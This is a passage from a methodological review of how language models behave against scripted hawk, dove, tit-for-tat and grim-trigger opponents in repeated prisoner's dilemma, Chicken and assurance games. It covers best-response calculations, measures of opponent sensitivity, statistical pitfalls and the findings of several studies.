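A model that misunderstands these scripts can escalate without hostility. Jung and colleagues quote the reasoning of Qwen3, an open-weight model, which estimated from the record that its opponent cooperated about half the time. It calculated that defecting would earn an average of 3 points and cooperating 1.5, so it defected. That calculation would have been correct against a random opponent, but Qwen3 was playing a zero-determinant script, and its defection reduced the chance that the script would cooperate on the next move.

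### Hawk and dove partners in Melting Pot

Researchers at Google DeepMind used similar partners before language-model agents became common. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from rewards. The benchmark tests how well these agents cope with partners they did not meet in training. One of its environments is a repeated game of Chicken, in which two players walk around a map collecting green "dove" resources and red "hawk" resources. When one player fires a beam at the other, the mix of resources each has collected determines their rewards.

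Two pure doves earn 3 points each, and two pure hawks earn nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove earns 2. The players then start collecting again, and trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters in an episode. In one scenario the partner typically plays dove, in another it typically plays hawk, and in a third it may play either, so the agent has to find out which. Agapiou and colleagues measure success by score, so an agent that plays hawk against a dove does well on their benchmark, but the same behaviour would count as escalation in a study of escalation.

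Tit-for-tat also has a different effect in this version of Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent does best against it by alternating between hawk and dove. The agent earns 5 when it plays hawk against dove and 2 when it plays dove against hawk, an average of 3.5, compared with 3 for constant restraint. An agent that escalates half the time against tit-for-tat may therefore be playing the best response.

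The benchmark also includes a partner that plays hawk until the agent punishes it and then switches to tit-for-tat. An agent that always yields cannot distinguish this partner from an ordinary hawk, so it never learns that punishment would have worked. Similarly, an agent that never attacks cannot distinguish a dove from grim trigger. But testing a partner can also hurt the agent. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, one partner tolerates a single defection and another retaliates forever after the first. Agapiou and colleagues advise cooperating with both, because the agent cannot know in advance which one it faces.

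Trained neural networks control these partners' movements, so they are not scripted opponents in the strict sense. For some of the more complex partners in the benchmark, the researchers wrote simple Python rules that switched between learned behaviours. Even the hawks play a mixture, because each player begins with one resource of each type. A partner that collects five hawk resources is six-sevenths hawk. The researchers could make the partner more or less hawkish by changing how much it collected.

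### From two moves to a ladder

Crisis simulations often have many levels of force, so an experimenter has to decide what a hawk does on each turn. On a ladder from 0 (no hostile action) to 9 (all-out war), one hawk could choose rung 9 on every turn, while another could start at rung 1 and then always go one rung above the model's previous action. These are different experimental treatments, even though both hawks escalate on every turn.

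The first hawk gives every model the same evidence and may end the game before the model has much time to respond. A hawk that stays on a middle rung, such as a limited conventional attack, would give the experimenter more turns to observe while keeping the opponent's moves independent of the model's.

Like tit-for-tat, the second hawk bases its actions on the model's. If the model stays at rung 0, the script stays at rung 1 for the whole game, which is only a minor provocation. If the model starts at rung 0 and copies the script's previous action, the two climb one rung every two turns and end up in all-out war, with the script reaching rung 9 on turn 17. Combining the two hawks' results would mix evidence about how models respond to a constant threat with evidence about how they respond to a rival that always outdoes them.

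The designer must also decide whether the dove only avoids hostile action or makes concessions too. A model that attacks after the dove has made concessions has had more evidence of peaceful intent than a model that attacks a passive dove. Tit-for-tat could copy the model's exact rung or respond with any action of the same general type. Grim trigger needs a threshold for starting retaliation, since a script that retaliates forever after a diplomatic protest would behave very differently from one that waits for the first shot.

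Cooperation and defection can be hard to define even in a fairly simple game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts tit-for-tat to a game in which two players exchange messages about their private hands and divide ten coins. The player with the upper hand values the coins more. A player cooperates by being honest about its hand and proposing to take all ten coins with the upper hand or none with the lower, and defects by lying and asking for all ten. An honest player with the lower hand who asks for five coins fits neither definition. The paper's tit-for-tat player is a prompted language model, which has to interpret such a case for itself and could make a mistake. A scripted opponent needs a coded response to every action the game allows.

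## What a difference between opponents means, and how to measure it

The simplest result of an experiment with scripted opponents is the opponent effect, which is the rate at which a model escalates against a hawk minus the rate at which it escalates against a dove, with all else the same. If a model escalates on 90 percent of its moves against the hawk and 20 percent against the dove, its opponent effect is 70 percentage points. The best way to play against a hawk or a dove depends on the payoffs, so a large effect is not necessarily a sign of self-defence, and an effect near zero is not necessarily a sign of hostility. A player that cared only about its own points would have no opponent effect in the prisoner's dilemma, a large negative one in Chicken and a large positive one in the assurance game.

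### Best responses in the prisoner's dilemma

In this example, a player faces a scripted opponent in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and knows both the script and the number of rounds. The player's best response is the plan that earns the most points against that script.

| Script | Best response | Points from the best response | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting |
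|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Defect in all ten rounds | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Dove | Defect in all ten rounds | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Random opponent (p = 1/2) | Defect in all ten rounds | 30 on average | 15 on average | 30 on average |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 30 | 14 |

Hawk, dove and random opponents do not respond to the player, so the player can treat every round as a separate game. If the script cooperates with probability p, defecting earns an average of 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 points and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting earns more whatever p is. Jung and colleagues quote Qwen3 working through these two formulas in the third round of a game and choosing to defect without estimating p.

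Tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond to the other player's moves, so defecting early loses more points than it gains, but defecting on the last move gains two points. Defecting in the ninth round as well would earn 5 points and then 1 in the last two rounds, instead of 3 and then 5.

A maximiser therefore defects on every move against both the hawk and the dove, so its opponent effect is zero. A model that always attacks would also have an opponent effect of zero. Tit-for-tat distinguishes the two, because over ten rounds the maximiser defects against it once and the hostile model defects ten times. A model with a positive opponent effect in this game gives up two points each time it cooperates with the dove. It may be reciprocating the dove's restraint, or it may have failed to identify the opponent as a dove.

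That second possibility matters because a real model has to guess the script, and while it keeps cooperating it cannot tell a dove from grim trigger. Attacking from the first move, instead of only on the last, gains 18 points against a dove (50 instead of 32) and loses 18 against grim trigger (14 instead of 32). If a player has narrowed the script to these two, attacking early raises its expected score only when the dove is more likely. So a player may attack a dove because it believes the dove will not hit back. As a player grows more confident that its opponent is harmless, it becomes less likely to attack if it is frightened, but more likely to if it is looking for someone to exploit.

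*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* describes a game against a dove in which a reasoning model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. The researchers also examined, sentence by sentence, the model's reasoning for a single decision against a dove. Its probability of defecting rose sharply only after the reasoning had settled on the conclusion that the opponent always cooperated.

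The prompt in those games gave a 70 percent chance of another round after each one, so the model could not predict which round would be the last. Without a known last round to exploit, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate throughout. Cooperation is also the best response to grim trigger as long as the model has never defected, but once it has, the best response is to defect for the rest of the game. A researcher who compares a model's moves with the best response therefore has to account for the earlier moves in the game.

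When the scripts and rules are simple, a computer can check every possible plan. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, did this for a ten-round game with three choices per round, which has 59,049 possible sequences of moves, compared with 1,024 in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

### The same behaviour in Chicken and the assurance game

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls Chicken an anti-coordination game, because each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. A maximiser always yields to the hawk and always attacks the dove, so its opponent effect is −100 points.

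In Chicken, a model that fought hawks and spared doves would be choosing the action with the lower payoff against both, although it would appear to be defending itself sensibly. It could still have a reason to fight the hawk if it did not know that its opponent followed a fixed rule, because some opponents do back down after punishment, including one of the partners in Melting Pot.

The assurance game reverses the pattern. In Affonso's standard version (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), attacking a hawk earns 2 points instead of 0, and attacking a dove earns 3 instead of 4. A player that maximises its points and knows the opponent's script therefore attacks every hawk and no dove.

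*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) names the two motives for attacking in these games greed and fear. Greed, T − R, is the gain from attacking a player who shows restraint. Fear, P − S, is the loss a player avoids by attacking when the other player attacks too. If either value is negative, the payoffs don't give a player that motive.

| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Best response to a hawk | Best response to a dove | Maximiser's opponent effect |
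|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | Escalate | Escalate | 0 |
| Chicken (5, 3, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 | Show restraint | Escalate | −100 points |
| Assurance game (3, 4, 2, 0) | −1 | 2 | Escalate | Show restraint | +100 points |

The numbers in brackets are T, R, P and S, in that order. An opponent effect of 60 points is therefore far from what a maximiser would show in Chicken and fairly close to it in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs don't explain the effect.

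### How likely an attack must be before attacking pays

Most opponents are neither certain to attack nor certain not to. Let q be the probability that the opponent attacks on a given move. The average payoffs are then:

Restraint: (1 − q)R + qS

Attack: (1 − q)T + qP

*Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) sets up the same comparison with R fixed at 1 and P at 0. Attacking earns more when

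q(P − S) > (1 − q)(R − T).

The left side is what an attack saves if the opponent attacks, multiplied by the chance that it does. The right side is what an attack throws away if the opponent is peaceful, multiplied by the chance of that. In the assurance game both P − S and R − T are positive, so attacking pays only when

q > (R − T) ÷ [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With payoffs of R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, this attack threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 1/3. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) expresses the point of indifference as a probability of cooperation, which is P ÷ (P + R − T) when S is zero. For these payoffs that probability is 2/3, which is equivalent to a 1/3 probability of attack.

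The inequality also applies to the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative and P − S is positive, so attacking is the better choice for every value of q. In Chicken, both differences are negative. This reverses the result, so attacking is better only when q is below the threshold.

The threshold can vary widely between assurance games. In Affonso's riskier version, with payoffs of R = 5, T = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, attacking is the better choice once q exceeds 1/4. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) uses R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/2. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality* holds R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0 and varies T. The threshold is 2/3 when T is 1 and falls towards zero as T approaches 3, beyond which the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A model that attacked in one of these games but not in another might have expected the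 same behaviour from its opponent in both.

### Separating fear from greed, and both from spite

The assurance game separates fear from greed better than the other two games because a player that attacks a peaceful opponent loses points. A player that wants points therefore has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above the threshold. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* adds that a misjudgement matters less in the assurance game. After an unexpected attack in the prisoner's dilemma, a player has to decide whether its opponent meant to exploit it or made a mistake, whereas in the assurance game an opponent has nothing to gain from exploiting it.

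Two frightened players can stay at war indefinitely in an assurance game. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) lists both mutual restraint and mutual attack as equilibria of this game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its move alone. A dove breaks the mutual-attack equilibrium because it doesn't attack.

But the dove cannot do this before the first move. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) quotes GPT-4o choosing the safe, uncooperative option in the first round of an assurance game, although all the players had signalled that they would cooperate. GPT-4o wrote that, with no history to rely on, at least one of them might not. A first-move attack against a dove is therefore weak evidence of hostility, and how long the attacks continue matters more.

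How long a player can reasonably fear attack depends on its initial estimate of q. Suppose a player estimates q as the share of attacks in the moves it has seen combined with an imaginary earlier record. If that record contains one attack and one peaceful move, the estimate starts at 1/2, then falls to 1/3 after the dove's first peaceful move and 1/4 after the second. With an attack threshold of 1/3, the player should stop attacking by the third round. If the imaginary record contains nine attacks and one peaceful move, the estimate stays at or above 1/3 until the dove has made 18 peaceful moves, so the player could reasonably attack a dove throughout a ten-round game. To call such a model hostile, an experimenter needs a longer game or a separate measurement of what the model expects.

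Spite can also motivate an attack in the assurance game. A player who cares more about finishing ahead than about its own score has reason to attack a dove, because it then earns 3 points to the dove's 0 instead of 4 each. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) separated fear from spite in an experiment with people by varying whether the opponent could attack. In the original game, two players each had a button and 1,500 yen. The first to press lost 100 yen, while the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer strike back. Almost half of the participants pressed the button, but only one of 26 did when the opponent could not attack and there was nothing to fear.

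*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the two-sided version with 176 Japanese students, an endowment of 1,000 yen and a loss of 500. Only 19.3 percent attacked. The threshold formula may explain why. If two attackers are equally likely to be first, attacking has the higher expected payoff once the chance of an attack exceeds 18 percent in the original game, but 33 percent in the later one. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the later study grouped its students by their taste in paintings, and about 30 percent attacked when the earlier researchers used groups of this sort. The later study had no version in which only one player could attack, so it could not by itself rule out spite.

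Fear can also change while the payoffs stay the same. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and three-person groups play this game against each other, because earlier work had linked greed to being in a group and fear to facing a group.

An experimenter could copy the one-sided version for a language model by giving the opponent no way to attack and saying so in the prompt. If the model understood the prompt and still attacked, fear could not explain the attack. Unlike an ordinary dove, this opponent would not need several rounds to show that it was harmless.

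All these inferences assume that the model responds to the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by disguising the prisoner's dilemma in stages, first rewording the task, then rescaling the payoffs and finally replacing the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". One model's defections depended on recognising the named game, not on calculating from the payoffs. Changing T from 5 to 3 may not change such a model's motive at all. Running the same scripts with neutral labels in two games with different thresholds would check whether a model responds to the payoffs. Against a random opponent that attacks 30 percent of the time, a maximiser should show restraint when the threshold is 1/3 and attack when it is 1/4.

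### The measures

Escalation against the dove is the rate at which the model attacks an opponent that never attacks. In the assurance game, a high rate late in a long game suggests hostility, spite or a failure to learn. In the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken, it may only mean that the model is playing for points. Researchers need to break the rate down by round, because a model that attacks the dove in the first three rounds of ten has the same 30 percent rate as one that attacks it in the last three.

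The opponent effect is a model's attack rate against the hawk minus its attack rate against the dove. A model that attacks the dove 90 percent of the time cannot have an opponent effect above 10 points, so a report has to give both rates along with the difference. Experimenters can also use other pairs of scripts. Jung and colleagues subtract a model's rate of cooperation with extortionate programs from its rate with generous ones. Unlike the hawk and the dove, those programs respond to the model's moves.

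The conditional response measures how the model reacts to the opponent's last move. It is the model's rate of escalation just after the opponent escalates minus its rate just after the opponent shows restraint. Affonso applies the same idea to cooperation and calls the difference the reciprocity index. The conditional response can't be measured with only a hawk or only a dove, because each makes only one kind of move.

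Tit-for-tat produces both kinds of move, but it can make a model look responsive when it is not. Imagine a model that decides before each ten-round game whether to cooperate throughout or defect throughout, and does each in 25 of 50 games. In the peaceful games, tit-for-tat cooperates every time. In the hostile games, it cooperates once and then defects. Counting every move after the first, the model defects after all 200 of the script's defections and after 25 of the script's 250 cooperative moves. Its conditional response is the difference between those rates, 100% − 10% = 90 percentage points, even though it never reacted to the script's moves.

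A random opponent avoids this error because its moves do not depend on the model's. The same model would defect about half the time after either kind of move, giving a conditional response near zero. Jung and colleagues also avoid the error with a stricter comparison. They take the model's rate of cooperation after both sides have cooperated and subtract its rate after it has cooperated and the opponent has defected, so the model's own last move is the same in both cases. The imaginary model would never have cooperated while tit-for-tat defected, so the researcher would have no cases of the second kind to compare.

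The share of variance due to opponent type is useful when an experiment has more than two scripts. It is the variation between the average results for each script, divided by the total variation across all games. A share of zero means the averages are identical, and a share of 100 percent means the script determines the result.

Huynh and colleagues applied this measure to a game in which six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120 units, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings. Each of five models played with five scripted partners, all five of which contributed 0, 2 or 4 units in every round, and the chance of catastrophe varied between games. For four of the models, the kind of partner explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in the model's total contribution, while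 the level of risk and its interaction with the kind of partner together explained at most 5 percent. For a perfect maximiser in the same games, risk and that interaction would have explained 50 percent.

A large share of variance does not mean that the model responds sensibly, or even in the expected direction. With partners that gave nothing, the target was out of reach, so the best response was to give nothing too. Qwen3-235B, one of the four, gave an average of 29.9 units with these partners, compared with 18.1 with partners that always gave a fair share. Reports should therefore give the averages alongside the share of variance, as they should for the opponent effect.

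It is also safer to calculate the difference between opponents separately for each model. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) analysed the cooperation rates of five models together and found that payoff size had a significant overall effect. Without one of the models, Grok 4.20, the effect was no longer significant and accounted for 0.9 percent of the variance. A pooled opponent effect could likewise come from one model that responds to its opponent while the others hardly do.

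### Two models with the same average

Suppose two hypothetical models, Model A and Model B, each play 50 games against a hawk and 50 against a dove. A game counts as escalated if the model attacks on more than half of its moves.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated games against the dove | 29 of 50 (58%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Escalated games against the hawk | 33 of 50 (66%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
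| Average | 62% | 62% |
| Opponent effect | 8 points | 64 points |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −11 to 27 points | 50 to 78 points |
| Share of variance due to opponent type | 0.7% | 43% |

If only the average were reported, these models would appear equally aggressive. The average also depends on the mix of opponents, which the experimenter chooses. With three doves for every hawk, Model A would escalate in 60 percent of games and Model B in 46 percent.

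The confidence intervals come from the standard error of a difference between two rates. With n games against each script, it is:

√[(dove rate × (1 − dove rate) + hawk rate × (1 − hawk rate)) ÷ n]

Model A's standard error is √[(0.58 × 0.42 + 0.66 × 0.34) ÷ 50], or 9.7 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the measured difference, so it runs from −11 to 27 and includes zero. Model B's standard error is 7.3 points, and its interval is far from zero.

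The experimenter can conclude that Model B responds to its opponent. Model A may respond weakly or not at all, but the data are also compatible with an effect as large as 27 points. If Model A's rates stayed at exactly 58 and 66 percent, it would take about 280 games per script for the interval to exclude zero. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true 8-point difference would require about 570 games per script.

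The same figures give each model's variance share. Model A's rates are each 4 points from its average, so the variance between scripts is 0.04² = 0.0016. A yes-or-no result with an average of 62 percent has a total variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356, and 0.0016 is 0.7 percent of that. Model B's rates are each 32 points from the average, so its variance between scripts is 0.32² = 0.1024, or 43 percent of the total.

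How to interpret the rates still depends on the game. In an assurance game, Model B would look mostly defensive, though its attacks on the dove would need explaining; Model A would be attacking harmless opponents more often than not. In a prisoner's dilemma, Model A would behave more like a maximiser than Model B would. In Chicken, Model B would be fighting the hawk in 94 percent of games, even though yielding would have earned it more.

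### Why turns are not independent observations

If each of these games lasted ten rounds, the experimenter would have 500 moves per script. Treating those moves as 500 observations can make a difference appear real without any extra games. Suppose Model A attacked on 58 percent of its moves against the dove and 66 percent against the hawk. With n set at 500, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the interval for the difference runs from 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero.

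The calculation fails because the moves within a game influence each other. After the first round, the prompt contains the model's own earlier moves, and a model that opened with an attack by chance may keep attacking for consistency with those moves or because it now predicts retaliation. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the opening attack also changes the script's later moves. Huynh and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 opened with the largest possible contribution in 103 of 200 games with scripted partners, and that its opening move explained 74 percent of the variation in its total.

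Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation between moves in the same game, written ρ. With m moves per game, the effective number of independent observations is roughly the number of moves divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5 and each game has ten moves, the divisor is 5.5, so 500 moves count as about 91 independent ones. Model A's interval then runs from −6 to 22 points. If the first move in each game determines the rest, ρ is 1, and the 500 moves count as only 50 independent observations, one per game.

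Papers often compute conditional rates from moves pooled across games. Affonso's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 use 648 pairs of consecutive rounds from 72 games. The paper reports Wilson intervals for such rates. These intervals treat every observation as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

Huynh and colleagues instead treat the game as the unit of analysis. They compute intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole games at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of these results. *Tracking Representations* also draws whole games for its intervals. For significance tests, Huynh and colleagues use permutation, which shuffles the condition labels among whole games to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

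Even whole games can be less informative than their number suggests. If an experimenter sets a model to always give its most likely answer, 50 games against a hawk may be nearly identical. If the 50 results are identical, a bootstrap gives an interval of zero width. Huynh and colleagues warn against taking such an interval as proof that the model always behaves that way.

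## How models treat scripted opponents in repeated matrix games

Most language models tested against scripts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate more with peaceful scripts than with hostile ones. The difference ranges from almost nothing to nearly 100 percentage points and can change greatly from one version of a model to the next.

### Random opponents from hawk to dove

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against random opponents whose probability of cooperating ranged in small steps from 0 (a hawk) to 1 (a dove). They repeated each game 100 times. The prompt told the model to get as many points as possible in the long run and listed the last ten rounds and both players' running totals. To check that the models understood the game, the researchers asked them about the payoffs and past moves. Accuracy was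 between 80 and 100 percent on most types of question, although Llama 2 had struggled with an earlier prompt that left it to add up the points itself.

All three models cooperated more as p rose, but their curves had different shapes. Llama 2 hardly cooperated until p passed 0.4. Its cooperation rose most steeply between 0.6 and 0.7, and it mostly cooperated after that. GPT-3.5's curve was flatter. It cooperated on 20 to 40 percent of moves with opponents that usually defected, and it did not cooperate fully even with the dove. Llama 3 cooperated on fewer than 30 percent of moves at every p below 1, then on nearly 100 percent when p was 1.

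Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as the most strategic and exploitative of the three models. Defecting is the best response to any random opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, and Llama 3 did play closest to it for most values of p. But it cooperated with the dove, the one opponent it could have exploited without risk.

Grim trigger would produce a similar jump. An opponent that cooperates 90 percent of the time has only a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 rounds without defecting. A player using grim trigger would stop cooperating early in most games and attack a usually peaceful opponent for the rest of the 100 rounds. When the researchers compared the models' moves with known strategies, grim trigger was the best match for Llama 3 at every level of hostility. It was also the best match for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 against hostile opponents, but both moved closer to a dove's strategy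 once p exceeded 0.6.

The researchers showed models only the last ten rounds because Llama 2 had resumed cooperating with a hawk, an opponent that always defects, when the prompt included the whole history. In those games, Llama 2 stopped cooperating after five to ten rounds but soon began again, and from about round 50 it cooperated fully. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting until the end. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 preferred positive words such as "cooperate" and had trouble using information from long prompts. The length of the history made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 was much slower to settle on defection.

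Llama 2's low cooperation with the hawk is therefore partly due to the set-up, because the researchers chose the history length that gave the result they considered logical. A ten-round experiment would not have revealed the problem. The paper's title also gives the models too much credit, because it compares them with people in earlier experiments, most of whom were playing other people, so the opponents differed as well as the players.

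### Response to the opponent and response to the clock

A random opponent never rewards restraint, so Fontana and colleagues could not find out whether the models would cooperate when cooperation improved their scores. Many of the scripts in Payne and Alloui-Cros's seven tournaments do reward restraint. The models made 31,949 decisions across these tournaments. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten scripts, a Google model and an OpenAI model. At the start, 20 of each model's 23 opponents were scripts, though none of the scripts was a pure hawk or dove. After each of the first four phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

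Each match could end after any round, and the prompt stated the probability. The table gives the share of moves on which the models cooperated. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Models | Chance of the match ending after each round | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Older | 25% | 47% | 80% |
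| Newer | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Newer | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Newer | 75% | 2% | 96% |

With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here, cooperating with grim trigger earns more than defecting only if the chance of another round is above one half. Cooperating therefore earns more when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved accordingly, while GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when cooperating no longer earned more. By the third phase of the tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending, no copies of GPT-4o mini remained, and by the fourth, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini.

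The contrast between 2 and 96 percent is weak evidence of how the models treat different opponents. Three-quarters of the matches in that tournament ended after one round, so most moves were opening moves, made before the models had any evidence about the other player. The two models were responding differently to the announced length of the game.

In the newer models' tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini both cooperated 99 percent of the time after mutual cooperation. After cooperating while the opponent defected, Gemini cooperated again only 3.4 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini 15.5 percent. Both models reacted strongly to defection, though GPT-4o mini was somewhat more forgiving.

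Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns strategic fingerprints. They describe Google's models as ruthless, OpenAI's as highly cooperative and Anthropic's as the most forgiving. The evidence about Anthropic comes from the seventh tournament, where Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played each other and two scripts. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again 63 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 percent and Gemini 9 percent.

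GPT-4o mini was three times as forgiving in that tournament as in the earlier one, although the payoffs and the chance of the game ending were the same. The models also became more forgiving in a tournament where the researchers put a random opponent back into the population after each phase. Gemini's rate of cooperation after being exploited rose from 3 to 11 percent, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 16 to 23 percent. The order of the developers stayed the same, but each model's fingerprint depended partly on who else was playing.

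Payne and Alloui-Cros report separate results for only two scripts. In the 10 percent tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 70 percent of its moves against grim trigger and 79 percent against win-stay, lose-shift, with 20 matches against each. Win-stay, lose-shift opens with cooperation, repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 points, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It returns to cooperation after mutual defection, which grim trigger never does, so the same early defection could lead to different totals against the two.

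A player that always defects against win-stay, lose-shift alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, for an average of 3, the same as mutual cooperation. A low rate of cooperation with this strategy therefore does not necessarily reflect a mistake or hostility.

### Four profiles among 25 models

Affonso tested far more models (25, from seven developers), including several from 2026. The study covers 38 games, but its cooperation rates come from ten of them, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten, and labeled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripted opponents, including a hawk, a dove, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

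Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso sorted the models by how often they cooperated just after the opponent cooperated and just after it defected. He describes four profiles in the main text and adds two weaker forms of reciprocity in the supplement for models that fall between them.

| Profile | Example | Cooperation after the opponent cooperated | Cooperation after the opponent defected |
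|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

These rates are not enough to show that the "grudge-holder" models hold grudges. Affonso compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does so either. Telling the two apart requires seeing what the model does after the opponent returns to cooperating. Affonso also does not apply the boundary between the profiles strictly. GPT-4.1 cooperated only 1.5 percent of the time after a defection, below the stated 3 percent limit for grudge-holders, yet Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

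Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperated more after its opponent defected. Affonso cannot say whether this came from its training text or from later tuning. Combining the games may also have contributed. If the model cooperated more in the games where its opponents defected more, the combined results would show more cooperation after defection even if the model ignored its opponent's moves within every game.

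### The mix of opponents

The two conditional rates pool a model's results against all its opponents, and different models had different opponents. The 16 mostly smaller models played each other, themselves and the scripts, five times per pairing in each game. The nine frontier models, the developers' larger and more capable ones, played only the scripts, once per script in each game.

This affects comparisons between the two groups. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 39.8 percent. Affonso takes the gap between Anthropic's larger and smaller models as a sign that cooperation increases with capability. But 72 percent of the moves that Opus responded to were cooperative, compared with half of those that Haiku responded to. If Opus had kept its two conditional rates and met Haiku's mix of moves, its cooperation rate after the first round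 would have been about

0.5 × 92.8% + 0.5 × 4.5% = 49%.

Haiku's actual rate after the first round was 37 percent, so the gap would have been about 12 points instead of more than 30. This correction is rough because a more cooperative model would also have drawn more cooperation from tit-for-tat and similar scripts. Still, it suggests that much of the gap came from the opponents.

GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, cooperated only about 2 percent of the time even after an opponent had cooperated. Its opponents mostly defected, but friendlier opponents would hardly have changed its average cooperation rate.

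### Hawk and dove separately

A heatmap in the supplement shows how often each model cooperated with each of the 13 scripts in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated with the dove on every move and far less with the hawk. The unconditional defectors rarely cooperated with any script.

The conditional rates suggest an opponent effect of roughly 86 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and close to zero for GPT-5 Nano. Claude Opus 4.6 never defected against the dove, and it opened every game with cooperation. If it then cooperated after 4.5 percent of the hawk's attacks, it would cooperate with the hawk about 1.4 times in ten rounds and defect on 86 percent of its moves.

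Comparing hawk and dove alone cannot show why GPT-5 Nano defected, because a maximiser's opponent effect would also be zero. GPT-5 Nano did not play skilfully against tit-for-tat, since it cooperated little with that script, which rewards cooperation until the last round. Retaliation does not explain its defection either, because it cooperated on only 2.4 percent of first moves, before any opponent had acted.

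GPT-5 Nano may have reasoned backward from the known last round. Affonso's word counts fit this explanation. In its written reasoning, the model used "optimal" and "equilibrium" more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and it hardly ever used "fairness". But a hostile model could have made the same moves.

Some of the more cooperative models diverged in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of games in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 percent. A player that wants points should cooperate with tit-for-tat or grim trigger until the last round and then defect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 57 and 59 percent of final rounds, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32 percent.

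Against the dove, the frontier Claude models cooperated even on the last move of the standard game, where defecting would have gained them two points at no risk. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may not have reasoned back from the end of the game.

For the frontier models, each of these results against a particular script comes from a single ten-round game. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, examined how many repetitions such comparisons need. They had ten open-weight models play five single-round games against each other, with 300 repetitions per pairing. The share of differences between models that they could detect kept rising until about 150 repetitions. Games against fixed scripts should vary less, because only one player is unpredictable, and a ten-round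 game provides more information than a single move. Still, one game cannot show how often a model would play differently. The conditional rates are more reliable because they combine dozens of games for each model.

### What is missing from Chicken

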